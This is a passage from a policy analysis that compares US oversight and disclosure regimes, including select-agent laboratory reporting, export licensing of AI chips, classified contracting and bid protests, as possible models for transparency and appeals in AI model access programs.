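The newest annual report on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page came out in September 2025 and covers 2024. The table shows its main figures (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025).

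| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 230 |
| – Academic | 82 |
| – State and local government | 66 |
| – Commercial | 39 |
| – Federal government | 31 |
| – Private nonprofit | 12 |
| Institutions registered for Tier 1 agents | 119 |
| People with access | 8,902 |
| People refused | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| Illnesses caused by releases | 0 |
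| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Institutions referred for possible fines | 1 |
| Security matters reported to the FBI | 14 |

The program attributed eight of the nine losses to record-keeping problems, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the missing material was found. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment. Many exposures therefore seem to happen where staff don't yet know what they are handling.

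In 2020, registered laboratories reported 69 releases and unregistered ones 89, according to a Federal Select Agent Program report (2022) obtained by the group Judicial Watch. By 2024, the number from registered laboratories had risen by 14, while the number from unregistered laboratories had more than doubled. Outsiders can't tell whether accidents became more common or laboratories became better at reporting them.

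Outsiders can also look for inconsistencies. The program reported that 224 releases led to medical care, but it attributed that care to 231 institutions. Some releases may have involved more than one institution, or one of the numbers may be wrong, but only someone with the records could find out.

The enforcement figures are less informative. The program concluded that most registered institutions follow the rules, citing "the small number of compliance issues" in its report. But it didn't publish how many violations its inspectors found. A year without suspensions could mean either that laboratories behaved well or that the program was lenient.

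Some totals are small enough to hint at where an institution is. For example, the program contacted only one registered institution about Tropical Storm Francine. Reports on secret surveillance have the same problem.

### How public reporting grew

For years the program reported its incident totals to Congress. The public could request copies of the reports, and CDC (2017) released 38 pages of them to John Greenewald of The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents.

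Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 and 2015 attracted wide press coverage. The program published its first annual report on June 30, 2016. CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) presented the report as a way to improve public understanding. It covered 2015, when the program had 291 registered institutions, carried out 216 inspections and refused access to 16 people, according to Healio's *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (2016).

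WKYC, a television station, quoted a complaint that the report's national totals were "useless to communities" wanting to know how safely their local laboratories operated. The criticism is fair, because residents can't learn from a national total whether a nearby laboratory had an accident. The program even withheld the name of the Army laboratory behind the anthrax shipments, which can't have done much for security because the press had already reported the name widely.

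The Federal Select Agent Program also began to publish figures on its own performance. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days, according to its own summary. AI developers could publish similar figures on their decisions on applications, for which Anthropic already has targets.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, supplied dead anthrax spores to laboratories working on defenses against biological weapons. Its staff killed the spores with gamma radiation, tested a sample for survivors and issued a "death certificate" for each batch. Laboratories that received only dead spores didn't have to register.

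On May 22, 2015, a private company told CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). Dugway had made 86 batches since 2004 and retested the 33 it still had, finding live spores in 17. It couldn't retest the 53 it no longer had, so some of those may also have contained live spores.

Auditors later counted 575 shipments of live spores to 194 laboratories and contractors. Finding them all took months, partly because some recipients had passed the spores on. According to U.S. Forces Korea, the Defense Department knew of only 86 laboratories in July 2015. The department reported no infections among laboratory workers, and the Army concluded that the low concentrations posed no risk to public health.

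Inspections had missed the problem for several reasons. The Army found that inspectors checked written procedures, the building and its cleanliness, but not how Dugway made the spores. They came only every two or three years. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to work less with select agents during them. National Geographic (2016) reported that the Defense Department's inspector general found similar problems across the military's laboratories. Inspectors often had too little training, and laboratories left known deficiencies unfixed.

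More frequent visits might not have been enough. Dugway tested only 5% of each sample, the smallest share of any Defense Department laboratory, according to The Washington Times (2015). But a laboratory can be certain that a batch is dead only by testing all of it, which leaves nothing to ship. Damaged spores may also be able to repair themselves after passing a test.

Dugway's paperwork was unreliable too. The Army found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared the documents used to certify that the spores were dead, and that managers had played down earlier accidents. An inspector who relied on those documents could easily have concluded that the spores were dead.

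CDC didn't suspend Dugway's registration until the end of August, three months after the company's warning. By then, Army investigators had found contamination outside the equipment meant to contain it. The Army blamed 12 people, including two former commanders, for various failures but found no single cause.

### What the auditors recommended

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then checked how often laboratories had mistaken live pathogens for dead ones. The program knew of 10 such incidents from 2003 to 2015. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 11 more and concluded that the true number was unknown. The program's incident form had no category for this kind of failure, and the government had no consistent definition of it. Health officials pointed out that an incident could go unnoticed if nobody fell ill or tested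 the material.

GAO also found inconsistent enforcement. The program had referred some laboratories to investigators for these failures, but it did not refer two 2014 incidents at the Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department. A published total of referrals would not have revealed this, because it leaves out the cases the program chose not to refer.

The auditors recommended a clear definition, a better form, guidance on killing pathogens and consistent criteria for referrals. The agencies agreed, and GAO later marked all the recommendations as implemented. Since November 2017 the form has included "inactivation failure" as a type of incident. But the annual report for 2024 gives no total for it, so the public still can't tell whether the mistake that led to the Dugway shipments has become rarer.

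A second audit, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), examined the program's independence. CDC and the Department of Agriculture branch both oversaw laboratories belonging to their own agencies. GAO recommended checking that each led the inspections of the other's laboratories, and assessing the remaining conflicts of interest. It also recommended concentrating inspections on the riskiest activities. By September 2020 the program was scheduling inspections partly by risk, using each institution's size, select agents and past violations.

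The military was slower to act. In 2018, 17 of the Army investigation's 35 recommendations were still incomplete, according to Navy Times' *Here's how the Pentagon will make sure it never accidentally mails live* (2018).

In 2017, GAO found that the program had become more transparent but that there was no consensus on what else to release, given the security concerns. The program later agreed to share common violations and their causes with registered laboratories, and planned to include them in a public report. Sharing them would help a laboratory fix its own mistakes without learning who else had made them.

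### What the annual report lets outsiders check

The annual report is most useful for judging misuse controls. It lets outsiders follow thefts, losses and releases from year to year, see what caused many of them and learn whether anyone fell ill. In 2023, for example, one worker became ill after an exposure but infected nobody else, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2024). But a report for 2010 would have missed Dugway's live shipments, which nobody had noticed yet.

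The report gives more information for judging fairness than any of the AI programs do. The law sets the rules for refusing people, and the program publishes how many it refused and why. Of the 18 people refused in 2024, seven were in the US unlawfully and six had serious criminal convictions. Four appealed, and all four lost. Outsiders can't tell whether those four decisions were right because the program publishes no details of the cases.

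The figures for institutions are harder to interpret. The program considered 15 new applications in 2024. It approved seven, applicants withdrew two, and six were still pending at the end of the year. It reported no refusals, but one of the approved applications dated from 2019. If a laboratory gives up after a wait that long, the program counts a withdrawal, even though the laboratory has effectively lost its chance to register.

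Coverage is the hardest to check. The closest equivalent for this program is whether every laboratory that holds a select agent is on the register. The report counts registered institutions but can't count those that should be registered and aren't. For example, the Dugway shipments put live anthrax in laboratories that thought they had no reason to register. The report also doesn't show whether enough laboratories have access to select agents for work on vaccines and treatments, although the law requires the program to keep the agents available for legitimate research.

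AI developers could publish a similar table of incidents without naming any participants. They should add how each incident came to light, which the pathogen program doesn't report.

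## Export licensing

A company may need a license from the US Commerce Department to export an advanced AI chip or another sensitive product. The department keeps individual licenses secret and publishes yearly totals, but Congress can obtain the full records. In November 2026 a House committee published some of these records, which showed, as the totals could not, that the department had approved chips for companies on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies.

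### How a license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter checks whether the rules require a license for its item, destination and customer. If they do, the exporter tells BIS what it wants to send, what the goods are worth, who will use them and for what purpose.

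By law, BIS has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. This period is paused only in a few situations, such as while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question. BIS can refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to a joint committee and, if necessary, to a more senior one.

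BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as a limit on quantity or a ban on resale. It can also check the end user, the organization that will use the item. Officials can do a pre-license check to find out whether the recipient is genuine and suitable, and a post-shipment verification to check that the item is where it should be.

These visits work better for a machine tool than for an AI chip. An inspector can count the chips in a data center but can't easily tell who is using them over the internet. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power in third countries, which they had been able to do without importing a chip.

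### Who can see the records

The confidentiality rule is subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS must withhold license applications, its decisions on them and evidence from its investigations, even if someone files a freedom of information request. The commerce secretary can make an exception by determining that a release is in the national interest. The law doesn't define "national interest" and sets no date for old licenses to become public.

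The chair of a congressional committee responsible for export controls can request any license record, and so can the ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee. Neither needs the other's consent. The committee can publish confidential records only if the full committee determines that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest". GAO, Congress's auditor, can also see the records but can disclose confidential ones only to Congress.

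The ranking member's right to demand records is most useful when the president's party controls Congress, because the majority may not want to embarrass its own administration. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand records on AI chip controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn*, 2026). A ranking member could probably also request the June 2026 list of institutions cleared to use Mythos 5, because the Commerce Department issued the list under its export control powers. That right wouldn't cover a list of participants that a developer had never given to the government.

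### The yearly totals

The newest figures are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025. Some are for the calendar year and others for the fiscal year, which ended in September.

| | 2025 | Missing from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | About 30,500 | Totals by country or type of item |
| Approval and denial rates | Not given | Both rates |
| Average processing time | 62 days | The wait for undecided applications |
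| End-use checks | 1,840, in 73 countries | How many found a problem |
| Civil penalties | $108 million | |
| Criminal convictions | 65 | |
| New licenses for companies on the Entity List, April to December | 16 | The companies and the items |

In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The other 15% includes applications BIS returned without a decision as well as denials. BIS processed about 20% fewer applications in 2025, but without that year's approval rate, outsiders can't tell whether it became stricter.

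Only 54 of the 1,840 end-use checks took place before a license decision or shipment, roughly one such check for every 560 applications. BIS doesn't publish how many checks were unfavorable, but the State Department does for weapons exports. Less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. The department doesn't choose its cases at random, so that share isn't the rate for all weapons exports, but it shows that the checks find problems.

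BIS presented the rise in its civil penalties, from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million, as proof of tougher enforcement. But $95 million of that came from one settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. Without it, the total would have been about $13 million, only $3 million more than in 2024.

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that face extra export restrictions. BIS contrasted its 16 new licenses with the more than 2,100 that the Biden administration had granted to companies on the list. The Biden total covers four years, or roughly 390 licenses per nine months, so the drop is still very large. BIS's count wouldn't include licenses for companies that are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies but not on the Entity List.

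### Applications that don't count toward the average

BIS called its 62-day average "significantly less" than the 90-day limit and about the same as 2024's 60 days. Its critics compared it with the 38 days of fiscal 2023. These averages cover only applications that BIS has finished processing, so they can be accurate and still leave out the worst delays. If BIS received 100 applications, decided 90 of them in 40 days each, and left the other ten untouched for two years, it could truthfully report an average of 40 days.

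In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), a trade group, companies reported export license applications pending for one to two years. Most (56%) said that comparable licenses used to take one to three months. Only 30% thought that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for other export control agencies. Companies with stalled applications may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence that long delays exist than of how common they are. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited reports that the agency was holding routine applications indefinitely.

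A bill in Congress, H.R. 8289, would fill much of this gap. According to a summary on Congress Docket, BIS would have to report every quarter how many applications it had approved, denied, returned or put on hold, along with average and median processing times by country and type of item. These reports would go to two congressional committees, so the public might still not see them.

### The 2025 reporting law

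The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which Trump signed on August 19, 2025, requires the commerce secretary to report to a House and a Senate committee at least once a year. For each application it covers, the report must list the applicant, the end user, the item, its estimated value and the decision. It must also include the date, location and result of each end-use check, and overall statistics.

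The committees could already request all of this, so the law's main effect is to make the reports automatic. It covers only recipients that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and are on either the Entity List or BIS's Military End-User List. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies doesn't count.

Exporters still worried about leaks. A lawyer warned in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) that a company could sue after a leak, but its reputation would already have suffered by then.

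The first report was due by August 19, 2026. As of early December, no one seems to have publicly confirmed that the committees received it. It may be late, or BIS may have delivered it quietly, since the law doesn't require anyone to announce it. The law also makes the report "subject to the availability of appropriations", which BIS could use as an excuse for not producing it. The law exempts everything in the report except the overall statistics from public disclosure, so an outsider could at least ask for those. A similar law for AI access programs should make the government publish the statistics and the delivery date.

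### The chip licenses that Congress published

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of applications by Nvidia and AMD to sell AI chips in China. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. It credited the committee's Republican chairman, but the law requires a decision by the full committee, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that members had voted for the release.

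Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about 26%. The approvals covered exports from December 2025 through May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list, accounted for 31% of the approved chips. The Pentagon added some approved recipients to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, so not every approval shows that officials ignored the list.

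The records also let outsiders see how good the vetting was. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk that someone would divert the chips as "low". A rating that never varies doesn't help officials decide which applications need a closer look. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had found that they had empty offices and links to companies under sanctions. A reporter can visit a company's office if the records name the company, but not if they give only a yearly total.

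Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny". Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than six months and that the approvals came with strict conditions. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four, so it didn't seem to be approving everything. That is fair, but companies may ask for more chips than they expect to get.

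The records described the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of May 11, and the release didn't make clear how many chips had reached China since then. Mast also didn't say whether BIS had approved any sales involving the two suspected fronts.

It's hard to tell how much the disclosure hurt the exporters. Nvidia's shares fell 3.3% that day and AMD's fell 7.7%, but the Nasdaq also fell 2.2%. The committee chose which records to publish. A committee that wanted to protect the administration could have kept the same records secret, so this kind of oversight depends partly on politics.

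### Britain's more detailed tables

The UK publishes licenses by destination, type of goods and value without naming exporters. In 2025 it made 10,921 decisions on standard individual licenses, 4% fewer than in 2024, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. These licenses cover weapons as well as dual-use goods, so the total isn't comparable with the US one.

The British tables show what kinds of goods the government approved for export to China in a given quarter and what they were worth. The US annual report doesn't, because its licensing total combines every country and every kind of item. The House committee's records show this information for two companies' AI chips, but they are public only because the committee voted to release them.

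Britain also gives more information about delays. In the first quarter of 2026, its newer licensing system closed 66% of standard applications within 20 working days and 92% within 60, so the other 8% took longer than about 12 weeks. Like BIS's average, these percentages leave out applications that were still open, but unlike the average, they show how many applicants had a long wait.

The British approach can expose license holders. If only one British company makes a certain sensor, a competitor who sees a license for that sensor in the table can guess who holds it, and can then read off the customer's country and the value of the deal. A table of AI participants by industry, country and access tier would carry the same risk, but even with its smallest categories merged, outsiders would learn far more about coverage from it than from a single worldwide total.

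### What the auditors found

The Commerce Department's inspector general has examined licenses that the public can't see. In one audit, the office reviewed 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS approved for exports to China from October 2017 through September 2022. None of the 76 approvals broke the export rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China report says*.

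This is more reassuring than the yearly totals because someone outside the licensing office compared its decisions with the rules. A sample of 76 would probably reveal a common mistake but could easily miss a rare one. The result also doesn't show whether the rules were strict enough.

The same audit found a gap in the licensing of "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States that US law treats as exports. In October 2022, BIS and other agencies exempted some of these releases from licensing, so a US company could share certain technology and source code for advanced computing and chipmaking with Chinese employees in the US without applying for a license. The yearly totals count license applications, so they couldn't have shown these releases. An AI program's count of participants could likewise leave out some users if a participant's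 contractors or customers can use the model without separate approval.

In 2025, GAO reviewed BIS's resources and its cooperation with other agencies, and found that BIS hadn't done any long-term workforce planning since 2016, although its workload had grown significantly. BIS officials blamed "volatility in the fiscal environment", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). This finding helps explain why BIS might struggle with its workload, and outsiders couldn't have learned it from an average processing time. By July 2026, the Commerce Department had also lost about 20% of its staff, according to the letter that the Senate Banking Committee published.

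### Approved recipients with public names

BIS names some approved recipients through its Validated End-User program. The US government vets a foreign company in advance, and exporters can then send it certain items without applying for a license each time. The company must accept on-site reviews by US officials. BIS lists the company in the export regulations, along with the items it may receive and the sites where it may receive them.

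US suppliers need the published names to know which customers they can ship to without a license. An AI developer doesn't have this reason to publish names, because it controls access to its own model and already knows whom it has admitted.

In September 2025, BIS announced that it was revoking the program's authorizations in China. It described them as a loophole that had let chipmaking equipment reach Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories there without a license. Exporters now need licenses to supply these factories, and BIS controls the factories' capacity and level of technology. The change gives the government more control over each shipment but the public less information, because individual licenses are confidential, while the list of validated end users was public.

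### After a denial

Under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS must notify an applicant before it denies a license and explain its reasons as far as national security allows. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. If BIS still denies the license, the applicant has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS. The under secretary's decision is final.

This is more than Anthropic or OpenAI promises a refused applicant. But the under secretary isn't independent of the agency that made the decision. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code also exempts most export control decisions from the law that normally lets people challenge a federal agency in court. An exporter might still be able to bring a constitutional claim but generally can't ask a judge to decide whether BIS acted unreasonably. By contrast, someone refused access to dangerous pathogens can go to court.

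Confidentiality makes an appeal harder to win because a company that believes BIS approved the same sale for a competitor can't look up the competitor's license. A company whose application has been pending for two years has no denial to appeal.

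## Classified contracting

A US company that loses a bid for a government contract can ask an office outside the agency to review the decision. The company's lawyers can read confidential records about the winner that the company itself may not see. The same process is available for some classified contracts. None of the AI access programs offers refused applicants anything similar.

### Getting a clearance

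Under the federal rules for contractors, a company can apply for classified work only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it and confirms that it needs classified information for government work. This requirement spares the government from vetting companies it doesn't need, but it favors companies with contacts. The trusted-partner list may also favor them.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, then decides whether to grant the company a facility clearance. It examines the company's legal status, its record and its senior managers, some of whom need personal clearances. The company must also disclose its foreign shareholders and directors, and its foreign debts and income. A foreign-owned company can still qualify if it limits its owner's influence, for example by giving the owner's voting rights to government-approved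 US citizens.

Employees who will handle secrets need their own clearances, which require a background investigation. Even a top secret clearance doesn't entitle someone to every top secret file, because they must also have a "need to know", meaning their work requires the information. AI developers could apply the same principle within a tier. A firm that tests power grids may need a model's help to attack grid equipment but not to attack a bank.

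Delays are a common complaint. At a public meeting in March 2026, an industry representative said personnel clearance decisions were taking longer and asked DCSA to explain why, according to the National Archives' *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026). Another speaker described an arrangement that lets small contractors and universities do secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building expensive facilities of their own. Something similar could help a small water utility that can't meet an AI developer's security requirements.

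A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes the judges' decisions without the applicants' names. Anyone can read how the judges treated a gambling debt or a relative in China, and compare cases. AI developers could publish their reasons for refusing access in the same way.

### What inspections find

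DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). It completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal 2025, some of them remotely. Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, but at its fiscal 2025 pace DCSA would need more than two and a half years to review every facility once.

The backlog had been worse in fiscal 2023, when DCSA completed only around a third of the reviews it was supposed to do. It asked for more staff that year, and its preferred option would have added more than 400 people. By September 2025, the office responsible for the decision had adopted none of the options, and its officials told GAO that DCSA hadn't supplied enough data to justify them. DCSA officials said they had found 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year that a review was late.

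DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025, and had closed 576 of them by September. Many of the violations were "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified computer system. Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, so the total, like counts of accidents at pathogen laboratories, depends on people noticing their mistakes and admitting to them.

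Reviewers had also found 1,032 weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed. About one in six concerned decisions about access, including whether employees had a valid need to know. This suggests an AI developer can't assume that a participant will limit access to the right employees just because the contract requires it.

The public knows these figures because Congress asked GAO for an audit. DCSA briefs contractors on common problems but told GAO that it does not compile an annual report on trends. Outsiders therefore get information about cleared contractors less regularly than about pathogen laboratories.

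### Closed oversight of the most secret programs

A special access program protects particularly sensitive work, such as a new stealth aircraft, with tighter restrictions than its classification level normally requires. Three bodies outside its management can inspect the program.

| | What it can see | Main limit | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's defense committees | Notices of new programs, with costs and reasons | The defense secretary can restrict some details to committee leaders | Only unclassified information, unless the executive branch declassifies more |
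| The Defense Department's inspector general | The department's records | The secretary can stop some audits on national security grounds | Unclassified reports and summaries |
| GAO | Records it needs for audits | It can't sue for certain intelligence records | Unclassified versions of its reports |

The committees' rights come from section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The Defense Department can't start a special access program until it has notified the committees and waited 30 days. The section also requires two yearly reports, one justifying each new program and one giving every program's milestones and costs. The section doesn't require the department to list the contractors or report security breaches, so a committee could receive both reports and still not know whether a contractor had leaked secrets.

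The department can leave a detail out of a report if the secretary decides that including it would harm national security. It must then give that detail to the chair and the ranking minority member of each committee. That is at most 12 people, counting those from the two appropriations subcommittees. They come from both parties, which makes it harder for an administration to confide only in its allies. But these lawmakers may have no cleared staff to help them understand a technical program.

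According to a note in the code, the requirement to send the two yearly reports ended on December 31, 2021. The 30-day notice for new programs is still required. The defense act for fiscal 2022 also bars the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the committees' access to classified programs they could already see, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*. The committees can probably still get the cost figures by asking, but outsiders can't confirm that they do.

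The inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. If the secretary stops an audit, the inspector general must tell congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary must then give them reasons. A developer could adopt this rule for its own reviewers, keeping the right to withhold a record as long as someone outside the company hears about every refusal.

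### The A-12 aircraft

In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, as a special access program. In April 1990, after reviewing the military's major aircraft projects, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney recommended that Congress keep funding it and gave no warning of serious trouble. About five weeks later, the contractors told the Navy that the aircraft would be late and would cost more than the contract's price ceiling.

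A Navy inquiry led by the lawyer Chester Paul Beach found that managers had seen signs of large overruns before Cheney spoke to Congress but had not passed on the full warning. Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991, after the government had paid the contractors more than $2 billion.

Section 119 was already in force, so the committees had a right to cost figures for the program, but this helped them little because the people supplying the figures were too optimistic. A reviewer with access to the Navy's own cost analyses might have caught the problem earlier.

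The system's defenders can point out that unclassified weapons also run over budget, so secrecy was at most part of the cause. The department also investigated its own failure and ended the program within a year of Cheney's assurance. And each additional person who knows about a secret aircraft could reveal it.

Closed oversight has sometimes challenged unnecessary secrecy. In 1992 the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that officials had not adequately justified making Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, a special access program. But the audit might never have happened without a leak. It followed a complaint from Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who had learned of the project from leaked information.

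### How a bid protest works

A bid protest is a formal complaint that an agency broke the rules when it awarded a contract or excluded a bidder. Most go to GAO, which handles them separately from its audits. Under GAO's rules, a typical protest goes like this:

1. The agency tells the losing company why it lost. In many competitions the company can request a debriefing, which covers the main weaknesses in its bid and the reasons for choosing the winner.
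2. The company files its protest, usually within 10 days of learning the grounds for it. If it files quickly enough, the agency normally has to pause the contract, although it can go ahead for urgent reasons.
3. GAO issues a protective order, which sets out who may see confidential records and what they may do with them. The company's lawyers apply individually for access. They must show that they don't help the client make competitive decisions, such as setting prices, and other parties can object to them. In practice they are mostly outside lawyers.
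4. The agency has 30 days to respond to the protest and hand over the relevant records. These may include the evaluators' notes and parts of the winner's bid. The lawyers see the full records, while their client sees a redacted version.
5. The lawyers generally have 10 days to comment. They can also add new complaints based on what they found.
6. GAO decides within 100 days of the filing. The lawyers and the agency receive the full decision, the parties propose redactions, and GAO publishes the rest.

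Suppose an agency marks a company down because its staff lack experience with a certain radar. The company's lawyers read the winner's bid and find that the winner's staff lack the same experience, but the agency didn't mark the winner down. The lawyers can present this to GAO without telling their client who works for the winner or what they earn. The client has to trust its lawyers' judgment about whether the case is worth pursuing, because they can't show it the best evidence.

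A lawyer who breaks the protective order risks a complaint to the bar and a ban from GAO cases, and GAO can dismiss the client's protest. These penalties are a large part of why a winning bidder can tolerate a rival's lawyers reading its bid.

The published decisions usually name both the protester and the winner. For example, GAO's *Reliance Test & Technology* (2026) identifies the protester, a Florida company, and the winner, Strategic Test Solutions of Alabama. A company can also protest before anyone wins, as in GAO's *The Ross Group Construction Corporation LLC* (2026), where an Oklahoma builder challenged its exclusion from a competition.

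### How often protesters get relief

The table uses figures from Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025). The last column is the share of merits decisions in which GAO sustained the protest, meaning it ruled for the protester.

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decisions on the merits | Protests sustained | Share sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% |
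| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% |

The unusual number of cases in 2023 came from one large procurement that led to many protests, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*.

Protesters obtained some form of relief in 52% of cases in fiscal 2025, far more than the 14% suggests. In more than 800 cases, the agency agreed to act on the complaint before GAO ruled. Agencies presumably do this when their lawyers see a mistake in the records, so the prospect of an outside review may correct more mistakes than the reviews themselves. But relief can be as little as a new evaluation, after which the same company may win again, so the 52% doesn't show how many protesters ended up with a contract.

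GAO can only recommend a remedy, but it must tell Congress when an agency doesn't fully follow its recommendation. In November 2026, GAO reported no such cases for fiscal 2026. It also reported deciding every protest within the 100-day limit, apparently not counting a 43-day government shutdown that delayed some of the 249 protests then in progress. A company that wants a binding order can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where protests have been increasing, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*.

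Critics complain that losing companies file weak protests to delay a rival's contract. The fiscal 2026 defense act included a "loser pays" provision that penalizes some unsuccessful protesters. Three lawyers from Covington & Burling argued in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) that the statistics showed no wave of frivolous protests. Their firm represents contractors, so they have an interest in the system, but the numbers mostly support them. Filings fell 39% from their 2016 peak, and protesters obtained relief in half of all cases, which would be unlikely if the system were full of baseless complaints.

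### Limits for classified contracts

GAO can hear protests over classified contracts, but a protesting company needs lawyers with the right clearances, and the agency may have to approve their access to a particular program. Few lawyers qualify, and a small company may struggle to find one. The public version of the decision may also leave out so much that other companies can't learn from it.

A company that doesn't know about a contract can't protest it. Federal purchasing rules let an agency skip the public notice if the notice would reveal classified information, and invite only a few companies to bid if disclosing the agency's needs would compromise national security. A protester must also be an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest. A firm that discovers a secret contract years later will probably have missed the deadline to protest.

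Protests also apply only to contracts, so if DCSA refuses a company a facility clearance, GAO won't decide whether the company is trustworthy. The Supreme Court similarly held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an employment appeals board could not review the reasons for denying an individual a clearance. An AI developer might likewise argue that only its own security staff can judge who is safe. But many refusals depend on ordinary questions, such as whether a firm has enough experience, and a reviewer could decide those without reassessing secret intelligence.

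### Copying the procedure for AI access

An AI access program would first need written criteria specific enough for a reviewer to tell whether the developer followed them. GAO mostly compares an agency's decision with the law and with the evaluation rules the agency announced before the competition. If a rule let a developer decide "in its sole discretion", a reviewer would have little to check. If the rule instead required two years of testing experience and a certified auditor's report, the reviewer could check whether a refused firm had both. Companies can also challenge unfair contract rules before bids are due. Similarly, an AI program could let a small firm challenge a rule that admits only existing customers, as long as it did so before the developer filled the program's places.

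The developer would also have to record its reasons when it makes each decision. Reasons written after a complaint may be excuses, and GAO tends to give less weight to new explanations that don't match the original record. For an automated refusal, the developer would need to record which check the applicant failed. It would also have to keep the files of successful applicants, since a refused firm's lawyers can't show unequal treatment from their client's file alone.

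Someone other than the developer would have to make the final decision. A private developer could agree in its terms to accept an arbitrator's ruling, and to choose the arbitrator through an outside organization so that it couldn't pick a friendly one for each case. The June 2026 order provides no appeal for the trusted-partner list. GAO would be an obvious candidate to decide such appeals, but its protest powers cover contracts, so Congress would have to extend them.

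A protective order could work much as it does now. If a security firm were refused access, its outside lawyers would see the applications of similar firms that got in, along with the developer's notes, but would not tell their client anything about them. The arbitrator would need a way to punish leaks, such as large contractual penalties and complaints to the bar. Even so, participants would have to accept that a rival's lawyers might read their files, and some might refuse to join. The developer could reduce the risk by showing the lawyers only the parts that bear on the disputed criterion.

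The 100-day limit would be too long. Participants' head start may last only a few months, so a firm that waited 100 days for a ruling could miss most of it. A decision within two or three weeks would be more useful, and many cases would be simpler than a dispute over a billion-dollar contract. Pausing everyone else's access in the meantime would leave defenders without the model, so the arbitrator should be able to grant the firm temporary access at a lower tier.

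Published decisions would also have to conceal more than GAO's do. They could replace company names with "Applicant A" and "Participant B", and omit the industry where it would identify a company.

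## Secret surveillance orders: published totals and cryptographic proofs

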